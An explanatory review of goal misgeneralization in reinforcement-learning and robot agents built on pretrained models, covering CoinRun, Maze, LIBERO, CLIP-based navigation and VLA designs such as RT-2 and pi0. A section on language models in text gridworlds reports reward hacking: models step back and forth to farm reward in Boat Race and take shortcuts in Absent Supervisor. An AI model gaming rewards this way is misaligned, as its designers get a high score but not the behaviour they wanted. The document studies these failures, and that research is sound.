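# Whether agents built on pretrained models keep the intended goal in new settings

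## Pretrained agents and the question of what goal they learn

A pretrained agent is a robot controller or game-playing program built around a neural network that learned from web images, text or video before it was trained to act. According to the newsletter Construction Physics, the robot companies Figure, Unitree and Physical Intelligence and the chipmaker Nvidia all use one such design, the vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA takes in camera images, a written instruction and data on the robot's state, and outputs a series of movements.

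Engineers build robot agents on pretrained models because robot data are slow to collect, while the web has pictures and descriptions of many objects that no laboratory robot has touched. If the network already recognizes pineapples, the robot can sometimes pick one up without having practised on them. A further question is whether the robot learned to fetch the object named in its instruction or to do something else that gave the same result in training.

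### How an agent learns to act

An agent's policy is the function that chooses its actions, taking what the agent observes, plus any instruction, and returning the next action. Given a picture of a worktop and the instruction "put the bowl on the stove", a robot arm's policy might output a short movement to the left with the gripper open. It then receives a new picture and outputs the next movement. Training makes small changes to the weights, the adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network, until its outputs improve by some measure.

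Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know beforehand, earning a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative reward for each wrong one. Imitation learning uses recorded demonstrations instead. For example, a person steers a robot arm by remote control, and training pushes the network to output the movement the person made at each moment. The recording doesn't include the person's reason for a movement, such as reaching for a bowl.

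A pretrained backbone is a network that learned from web data and serves as the main part of an agent. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, task-specific dataset. For example, a model that can already name a ketchup bottle in a photograph might learn from a few dozen demonstrations how to lift one into a basket. Such agents tend to have trouble under distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those the agent meets later. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a network that learns to identify tumours on tissue slides from one hospital and may do badly on slides from another. A robot may likewise do badly in a kitchen different from the one it trained in.

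### Losing the skill and losing the goal

Shah and colleagues tested the sphere-visiting agent in two changed settings, and it failed differently in each. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. The second test involved a partner bot. During training, the partner had often visited the spheres in the correct order, so following it earned reward. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though its input included its past rewards. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue a proxy goal that had coincided with the intended goal in training.

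The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to go right, and they generally ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.

"Goal" in this literature describes behaviour. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the agent has an inner representation of the goal or a desire for it. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the new setting, the agent still has the capabilities the intended goal needs, meaning that a little extra tuning would bring them out, but that its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. Langosco and colleagues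 express a similar idea in probabilities. For a recorded path τ, they compare p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if the policy pursues some reward, with p_dev(τ), its probability if the policy is a device with no goal. They identify goal misgeneralization when the policy earns low reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). They computed both quantities in a small gridworld and acknowledged that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

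A low score alone doesn't show whether an agent lacks skill or is pursuing the wrong goal, so researchers often measure its score on a likely proxy goal as well. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), policies that scored badly on the true goal still scored well on a proxy that was not used in training, so they had kept enough skill to pursue some goal.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Neither condition is rare. They expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because a proxy may rest on simpler features or supply more frequent feedback. If pretraining makes an agent's skills more robust in unfamiliar settings, it also removes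 harmless failures, such as getting stuck in a corner. A larger share of the remaining failures may then be competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

### Why pretraining should help

A network that starts from random weights has to learn every concept from pixels. If "coin" and "rightward" both explain its rewards, it will probably settle on whichever is easier to learn. A network that has seen thousands of captioned pictures of coins already has the concept of a coin, so a small amount of evidence should be enough to attach behaviour to it.

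John Wentworth made an early version of this case in *Alignment By Default*, a 2020 online essay. He observed that networks trained only to predict often represent a concept such as "tree" simply, in a single neuron or in one direction in the activity of a few. A later learner with access to such a network can score well by using that representation directly. Wentworth was mainly concerned with human values, and he thought it would be much harder to find the right concept inside a network and tie behaviour to it than to get the network to learn the concept. He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would contain a simple representation of human values at about 70%, and the chance that later training would then find and use it at only 10 to 20%.

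*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tests whether pretrained models can resolve ambiguity about their task by choosing which examples a person labels. If a classifier has seen only red squares and blue circles, for example, its training data don't show whether it should sort a blue square by colour or by shape. The researchers fine-tuned image networks on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, 95% of which appeared against the matching background. Each network then chose further pictures for a person to label by picking those it was least sure of. Pretrained networks singled out the mismatched pictures, such as a landbird over water, and needed a fifth as many labels to reach the same accuracy as with randomly picked pictures. Networks without pretraining did no better, and sometimes worse, with the pictures they chose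 than with random ones.

So pretraining helped the network find the examples that show which cue is intended. A person still had to label those examples, and a robot learning from a fixed set of demonstrations can't ask anyone for labels. Tamkin and colleagues also found that pretraining made the combinations of bird and background much easier to distinguish using the network's internal features, so both the intended cue and the misleading one became easier to use.

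### Why it may not

The opposing argument starts from that last finding. The backbone supplies many concepts, and the action training determines which ones drive behaviour. If several cues predict the right action equally well in the demonstrations, nothing in that training favours the one the designers intended.

Shah and colleagues found similar behavior in Gopher, a pretrained language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of asking a user for the values of two unknown variables and then computing a sum. It also handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to compute 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only afterwards. Gopher could do the arithmetic, and the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known, but every example had involved asking a question first.

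A toy case shows how an agent's starting weights can determine which goal it learns. Suppose a policy scores each spot on the screen as w_c·c + w_r·r, where c records whether the spot holds a coin and r whether it is the right-hand end, and heads for the spot with the highest score. In training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so c = r everywhere and each training step changes w_c and w_r by the same amount. Their sum grows until it fits the data, but the difference between them stays the same. If the coin is then moved, its new spot scores w_c and the empty right-hand end scores w_r, so the policy heads for the coin only if w_c was larger than w_r before training.

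Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove the general version for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, under the condition that the training loss has a minimum. The final weights are the sum of two parts, one that the training data fully determine and one inherited from the starting weights, which covers only the directions in which the training data never vary. Pretraining changes the starting weights, so it can alter behaviour on inputs unlike the training data but not on inputs like them. It can therefore affect what the agent does in the coin case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will lead the agent to pursue the coin.

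The problem is worse when the proxy is imperfect, meaning that the training data contain some exceptions to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a cat-and-dog classifier whose training photographs show 90% of cats indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors. Despite the exceptions, such a classifier will probably rely on the setting, and their experiments suggest that pretraining doesn't fix this. When they tinted photographs so that colour predicted the label in training but not in testing, pretrained networks had almost no advantage over networks trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy. The advantage was substantial when the change was something new, such as an unfamiliar tint or upside-down pictures. Better data did help with bias. Fine-tuning a hair-colour classifier on 64 carefully balanced examples gave more robust results than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, a large and biased collection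 of face photographs.

These are image classifiers, and a policy acting over hundreds of steps may behave differently, but a robot result points the same way. *APT* (2026) tested Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5, trained with a method meant to protect its backbone from damage during action training. It handled familiar instructions in changed layouts but scored near zero on new tasks. The researchers then changed the order of the action training. They first taught the action expert, the smaller network that produces the movements, from images and actions alone, and added language only afterwards. Performance on new tasks rose substantially, and the gain over π0.5 held even without the extra image-and-text data that π0.5 had used. On one set of rearranged scenes the new policy did worse than π0.5, mostly through capability failures that left the goal intact, in which it went for the right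 object but failed to avoid an obstacle on the way.

### LIBERO, the common yardstick

Much of the evidence on robot arms comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study robots that learn one task after another. Each of its 130 tasks pairs a written instruction with a starting scene and a condition that the simulator can check, such as the bowl being on the plate. Policies learn by imitating 50 demonstrations per task, which human experts recorded by steering the simulated arm.

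Liu and colleagues grouped the tasks into three suites of ten and one of a hundred, and split the last into 90 short tasks and ten long ones. Papers on VLAs, such as *Libra-VLA* (2026), generally treat the ten long tasks as the fourth suite. The example instructions come from the list in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025).

| Suite | What differs between its ten tasks | Example |
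|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move, given its position | Move the black bowl next to the ramekin onto the plate |
| Object | Which object to pick up | Pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects in the same places | Put the bowl on the stove |
| Long | A sequence of several steps | Put one mug on the left plate and another on the right |

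LIBERO-Goal is the most relevant to the question of goals. Its ten tasks share one scene, with a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle, a stove and a cabinet in fixed positions. The tasks include putting the bowl on the stove, putting it on the plate, and turning the stove on. The first camera image doesn't indicate which task to do, so a policy that succeeds on all ten must be using the instruction.

The policy may not be using what the instruction means. With only ten fixed instructions, it can learn to treat each one as a label for a practised routine. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this on the Long suite by replacing each instruction with a bare label such as "Task 5". On their measure of how well a policy learns each new task, from 0 to 1, policies given the labels scored 0.50 and policies given the real instructions scored 0.48, with no statistically significant difference. The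 result may not hold for a VLA, because their policies were small networks that received the instruction as numbers already computed by a language model. But it does show that a policy can get a good LIBERO score without understanding the wording. The simulator's check also records only whether the required condition came true, so an arm that drops the bowl and an arm that neatly carries it to the wrong place both score zero.

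To learn more, researchers have to change the test conditions, which they have done in six ways. With a policy trained to put the bowl on the stove, they can swap the bowl for an object it never handled, such as a saucepan, or reword the instruction as "set the dish on the hob". They can change the layout by moving the stove to the other side of the worktop, or ask for a new task with familiar objects, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove. They can also test the policy in a new place, such as a stranger's kitchen, or on a robot with a different arm or gripper. Several of these tend to change at once in a real kitchen, so a failure there is hard to trace to any single one.

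## Tests that separate the intended goal from a proxy

Failures are easier to trace in a small game than with a robot in a kitchen, because the experimenter writes the program that generates the levels and can change one thing at a time. Researchers usually train an agent on levels where the intended goal and a suspected proxy call for the same behaviour, then test it on levels where they call for different behaviour and score it on both goals. Robot researchers run a similar test, called target replacement, in which they keep the scene the same and name a different object in the instruction.

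*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines exactly when a level distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy. A level doesn't distinguish them if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, a maze with cheese in its top left corner can't distinguish "find the cheese" from "go to the top left corner". A level distinguishes them by a margin C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly never loses reward on non-distinguishing levels, so training on more of them can't correct it.

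Separate scores for each goal can still mislead. An agent that runs past a coin sometimes touches it by accident, and one that falls into a pit reaches neither goal. Researchers therefore also estimate how often an agent would hit the target by luck and check that the agent can still play the game.

### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues gave agents 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. They trained each agent on 100,000 generated levels. They measured lack of skill by how often the agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and pursuit of the wrong goal by how often it missed the coin and ran on to the end when the coin was in a random reachable place. They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed at random in 2% of the levels, and randomizing more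 levels helped further.

To account for coins collected by luck, they also worked out how often a policy would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end missed it slightly less often, so the coin may have had a small influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it ignored the coin altogether.

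In another experiment, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level instead of only a few, placing it anywhere between some point and the right-hand end. Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere in the level, on average over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 levels. A likely explanation is that running to the end no longer always worked in training, whereas heading for the coin did.

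These tests show that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but they don't show what it was pursuing. Ordinary CoinRun has a wall at the right-hand end, so "go right" and "go to the wall" are also indistinguishable. Langosco and colleagues built a wall that the agent could walk through, and it did so all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Those estimates were about the same with or without a coin in view. So the critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different proxies.

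### Maze, and what "colour" meant

In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. When Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear in a gradually wider region around the corner. The Maze agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, while the CoinRun agents needed only a little variation to stop doing so.

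In another version, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location was no longer a cue. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way. This suggests that the agent had learned to look for yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether agents follow an object's colour or its shape. They first found that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made the lines disappear about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They drew new objects in pure colours, made the mazes smaller and removed dead ends. Because an agent heading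 for one object stepped on an invisible second one by chance about 20% of the time, they counted reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference.

They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and played just as well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line. They suggest this is because of how a screen encodes colour. An agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, called the red, green and blue channels, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would follow a green line, while one that used the red channel would go for the gem.

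Further tests only partly supported this explanation. On a black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red and a green line, as it predicts. But an agent's choice between those lines explained only 56% of the variation in its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Rare exceptions also appeared among 512 other agents trained to find a white line. Only one of them played well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

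So "the agent learned colour" was too coarse a description, and one trained agent may not be typical of its training procedure. Many robot studies test only one or a few trained policies, and their results could also depend on the seed.

### How many distinguishing levels are enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that a small share of distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to rule out a proxy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and training can stop once the average score is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at that policy. If pursuing the proxy then loses at least C on a share β of the levels after training,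 the average loss across those later levels can exceed β·C.

The proposed remedy replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary that picks the levels where the agent has the most regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on a level. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret on the levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the reward is correct even in rare levels and that the adversary can reach those levels.

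The same researchers tried both approaches in three small gridworlds, varying α from 0.001% to 10%. The table shows the α that ordinary training needed, with CoinRun for comparison.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Run to the right | 2%, the smallest share tested |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
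| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method still worked at 1%. The best results came from an adversary that could edit levels and was given the exact best possible score for each one, calculated by a separate program. This method worked in all three games at every share above zero. In a real task nobody knows the best possible score, so the adversary has to estimate it from the agent's past results. With that estimate, the same method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, probably because the agent rarely did well by chance on the distinguishing levels, which made the estimates too low.

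Langosco and colleagues introduced Keys and Chests with an agent that earned reward only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

An agent can also learn a proxy when its training rewards distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. In a gridworld from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than agents trained on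 long episodes. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, fixed the problem.

### Training on one goal and then another

A pretrained agent's earlier training affects how it approaches a new task, so experiments on sequential training are relevant. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them again on a different object. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair.

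The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Agents still preferred features they had learned to pursue in the first stage after the second, even when the second goal didn't include them. If the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and agents learned the new one less well.

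Their mathematical model explains how this can happen. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the weights of its colour and its shape. Training raises both weights of the goal object equally until its value reaches a fixed target, say 1. If all weights start at 0, training on a red cross raises red and cross to 0.5 each. A red diamond then already has a value of 0.5 because of red, so training on it raises red to 0.75 and diamond only to 0.25. Given a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent is expected to go for the cross, although its latest training rewarded diamonds. Without the first stage, diamond would have reached 0.5 and cross would have stayed at 0.

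The full model also lets some features gain weight faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences overall.

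Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, the opposite of the original Maze result. The agents saw images 128 pixels wide instead of 64, which may have made shapes easier to tell apart. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. They argue that the many similar sequences make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason to be cautious when interpreting any single agent's preferences.

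### A navigation agent with a pretrained encoder

All of the agents above started from random weights, and their first training stage was reinforcement learning in the same kind of game, which is quite different from learning about objects from web pictures. There is much less evidence about agents with pretrained parts.

The closest match to the CoinRun design is *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers, 2024). A simulated robot had to find a named object, such as a fridge, in a house it hadn't seen. It processed images with CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions to give a picture and its description similar numerical codes. The CLIP weights stayed fixed, and reinforcement learning trained a smaller network to turn the codes into movements.

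The 20 training houses all had blue living rooms, red kitchens and green bedrooms, and every target object was in its usual room. The researchers removed windows and wall decorations, and gave each type of object a single appearance. In the test houses, they changed the layout and then the wall colours of one, two or three rooms. Some changes were deceptive, meaning another room now had the colour that the target's room had in training. An agent that only finds new colours confusing should do equally badly with any change, while one that uses colour to find the room should do worst with deceptive changes.

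The agent's success rate fell by 69% when only the wall colours changed. The researchers concluded that it had learned to search for the colour of the target's room. For example, when the bedroom and living-room colours were swapped, it looked for the sofa in the bedroom, which was now blue. Earlier work on the same design had found that CLIP's codes contain information about which objects are in view and where they are. The agent therefore had the information it needed to find a sofa, but the codes also contained wall colour, which predicted the reward just as well.

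Their remedy also used CLIP. They computed its codes for the phrases "a photo of a blue wall", "a photo of a red wall" and "a photo of a green wall", took the difference between two of them, and added it to the code of the current picture:

new code = picture code + 50 × (code for one wall colour − code for another)

The agent received a new random difference at every step, so it could no longer rely on wall colour. Success then fell by 23% instead of 69%. However, the remedy used a different version of the navigation network from the main colour test, so the change of network may account for some of the improvement. The method also requires someone to name the misleading cue in advance. The two experiments tested only this agent and its remedy, so they don't show whether an encoder trained from scratch would have relied on colour more or less than CLIP did.

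### Language models in text versions of these tests

The arithmetic test in which Gopher asked "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2 has the same design but doesn't involve a game or robot. Gopher picked up the proxy from the examples in its prompt, since nobody had changed its weights.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. It saw the grid as text and chose one step at a time. When a door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wasted steps went towards the key.

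They also built a maze with two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. Because the paths are equally short, taking the one with the key isn't a failure at the intended goal, and the drop in success is small. The result shows that an object that looks like part of a goal can attract a pretrained model. But the model had no training on this task, so the result doesn't show a proxy learned from rewards, like the one in Keys and Chests.

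*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text for language models. In five of the nine environments, the agent receives one reward while a second, hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, for example, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. This is a problem of specification gaming, in which the reward itself is flawed, whereas goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct.

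In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini, without any training on the game, stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly. The reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got almost the highest possible hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. These models did badly on both scores before training. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions scored about 22 on the visible reward in Boat Race and close to 0 on the hidden one, when completing laps would have earned about 50. In another game, Absent Supervisor, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same kind of shortcut.

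One result shows that an agent can score well without understanding the off switch. In a game that tests whether an agent lets itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score, the same score an agent that understood and accepted the switch would have earned. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch tile for something to collect and had walked onto it on purpose.

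The set also includes games whose reward is correct. In Distributional Shift, the agent has to avoid lava that has moved since training. All four large models scored below zero without practice. In one run, GPT-5-mini walked towards the lava because it misjudged which column it was in, which is a capability failure. When Çağatan and Zhao trained the smaller models, the models' scores on test levels rose along with their training scores.

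### CoinRun with a pretrained encoder

No published study appears to have run CoinRun or Maze with a pretrained encoder. The closest work may be a 2023 study by Starace. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites it as an attempt to steer agents towards the intended goal with written task descriptions.

The missing experiment would train at least three kinds of agent on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. One kind would start from random weights, one would use a frozen encoder such as CLIP, and one would fine-tune that encoder while learning to play. Each kind would be trained several times, with the coin's position randomized in a different share of levels, such as 0, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. All the agents would need to do about equally well on ordinary levels, because we can't tell which goal an agent has learned if it keeps falling into pits. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's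 results suggest using dozens of seeds for each condition.

The researchers would also have to check that the encoder can detect the coin. CLIP was trained on web images and may not recognize a small cartoon coin, especially in an image 64 pixels on a side. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output could test whether that output contains the coin's position. If it doesn't, an agent that ignores the coin shows a limit of the encoder, not an effect of pretraining on goals.

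Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests that the starting weights could matter when no levels are randomized, but it doesn't show in which direction. It is more useful to measure what share of levels must be randomized for each agent to learn to pursue the coin. If a pretrained agent needed 0.1% and an agent trained from scratch needed 2%, pretraining would have reduced the evidence needed, as it did for Tamkin and colleagues' bird classifiers. If both needed the same share, knowing what a coin looks like would have given the pretrained agent little help in learning to pursue it.

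## How a pretrained model is turned into a robot policy

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and writes text. A robot arm needs numbers several times a second that specify how far to move and turn the gripper and how wide to open it. To connect the two, engineers must decide how the model will represent movements and how much training on movements may change what it learned from the web. Both decisions affect whether the robot follows its instructions.

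VLAs process their inputs in much the same way. A vision encoder divides each camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The instruction is split into tokens, the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes, and each token is also turned into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, then processes all these lists as one sequence. Its attention layers let each position in the sequence use information from the others, so the position for "bowl" can take in information from the image patches that show a bowl.

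### Movements as text

In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained vision-language models to write robot movements as text. At each step, the model receives a camera image and a question asking what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and it answers with eight whole numbers. One marks the end of the task, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its angle, and the last gives how far open it is. For every quantity except the end marker, the researchers divided the range into 256 equal bins and used the bin number.

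Suppose the gripper can move between 10 cm backward and 10 cm forward in one step. Each of the 256 bins is then 20 ÷ 256 = 0.078125 cm wide. A demonstrated movement of 3 cm forward is 13 cm above the bottom of the range, and 13 ÷ 0.078125 = 166.4, so it falls in bin 166, counting from 0. In training, the token for 166 is the correct answer at that place in the sequence. When the model later outputs that token, the robot's software converts it to the middle of the bin, −10 + 166.5 × 0.078125 = 3.008 cm. The error here is less than 0.1 mm, and for any movement within the range it is at most half a bin, or about 0.4 mm.

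This design adds no new parts to the network. One of the two models that Brohan and colleagues used already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1000. The other didn't, so they reassigned its 256 least used tokens to stand for numbers. Training then works as it does for text, by minimizing −log p(correct token), where p is the probability the model gives to that token. The loss doesn't depend on how close a wrong answer is to the right one. If the right answer is 166, putting 90% of the probability on 167 gives the same loss as putting 90% on 20, as long as 166 gets the same probability in both cases.

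OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, uses the same kind of bins. The main drawback of this method is that it is slow, because the model generates tokens one at a time. The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three movements a second and had to run on a cloud service. The number of tokens also grows with the number of motors and the length of the plan. For a two-armed robot that needs 14 numbers per movement, a plan of 50 movements would take 700 tokens.

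A compression method called FAST shortens the sequence. It describes each motor's path as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounds the sizes of those waves, and gives each common combination its own token. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a FAST-based policy still needed about 0.75 seconds on a desktop graphics card to produce one second of movement.

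### Movements from noise

Physical Intelligence's *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to process images and instructions, and an action expert to generate movements. It starts from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and adds an expert with 300 million, which began with random weights. The expert uses what PaliGemma has computed from the images and the instruction through its attention layers, and outputs 50 movements at once.

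The expert learns by flow matching, a method that trains a network to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. Training takes a demonstrated chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The straight path from one to the other has the direction A − ε. The expert, written v, has to predict that direction from the mixture and the observation o, which includes the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles:

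loss = average of ‖v(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, ε − A, but their rule for producing movements needs the sign given here. On the robot, the policy starts from fresh noise at τ = 0 and applies this rule ten times:

A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 × v(A^τ, o)

For example, one number in the chunk might be a forward movement that should come out at 3 cm, starting from a noise value of −1. The right direction is 3 − (−1) = 4, so each of the ten steps adds 0.4. The value goes from −1 to −0.6, then −0.2, and reaches 3 after the tenth step. The backbone runs once per chunk, and only the small expert runs at every step.

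In practice the predicted direction changes along the way, because the expert isn't given the destination in advance. Suppose half of the demonstrators went around a cup on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output the movement directly with a squared loss would output the average of the two paths, and the robot would hit the cup. The flow-matching expert also heads for the average at first, but after a few steps the partly formed movement leans to one side, and later predictions move it towards the demonstrations on that side.

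The same property affects how such a policy fails. If the demonstrations in a scene include reaching for a mug and reaching for a plate, an expert that ignores the instruction will reach smoothly for one or the other rather than hover between them. When it reaches for the wrong object, it looks like a competent policy pursuing a wrong goal.

### What robot training does to the backbone

Training computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the error, working back from the output towards the input. In π0, the gradients pass through an action expert, whose weights are initially random, and then into the pretrained backbone. Driess and colleagues found that letting these gradients into the backbone slows training and makes the policy less responsive to language. In one of their examples, they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked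 up a piece of trash instead.

One protection is co-training, which mixes web data into the robot training to help the model retain what it learned in pretraining. Brohan and colleagues measured the effect on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. A 5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9% of trials when they trained it from random weights, in 42% when they fine-tuned the pretrained version on robot data alone, and in 44% when they added web data. At 55 billion parameters, adding web data raised success from 52% to 63%. With the smaller model, it raised success on easier unfamiliar objects from 24% to 60% but lowered it on unfamiliar backgrounds. Since the researchers ran each instruction only one to five times, some of this variation may be noise.

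Freezing the backbone should protect it completely, but it then can't learn anything about movement. Driess and colleagues' policy scored 0% with a frozen backbone, which they attributed to the backbone's features not containing enough of what a robot needs. In the simulated pick-and-place tests in *APT*, a policy whose backbone received no fine-tuning moved familiar objects to the right place in 90% of trials. With unfamiliar containers it succeeded in only 40%, compared with 66% when the whole network was trained together. Freezing may have done much less harm in these tests because they used a different backbone and simpler tasks.

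Knowledge insulation, Driess and colleagues' own method, gives the backbone a different teacher. The backbone learns to predict the demonstrated movements as FAST tokens, as in the text design, while the action expert learns the same movements by flow matching:

loss = −Σ log p(correct token) + ‖v(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The expert can still use the backbone's features, but training stops its gradients before they reach the backbone, so the first term trains only the backbone and the second only the expert. The two outputs also can't attend to each other, so neither can be copied from the other. On the robot, only the expert produces movements, and the policy skips the slow step of generating tokens. The first term can also include web data, because captions and answers to questions are tokens too.

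Driess and colleagues compared the options on two main tasks. In one, the robot cleared a table, following commands about which object to pick up and which bin to put it in. In the other, it opened a drawer in a kitchen it had never seen, put objects inside and closed it.

| Training signal for the backbone | Success | Following the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0% | Not meaningful at 0% success |
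| Expert's gradients only (π0) | Poor on the drawer; needed 7.5 times as many training steps on the table | Poor |
| Action tokens only, with no expert | Good on the table but took twice as long; often failed to open the drawer | Good |
| Action tokens and expert's gradients | Mixed on the table, poor on the drawer | Poor without web data, good with it on the table |
| Action tokens, with the expert insulated | Highest on both | Good |

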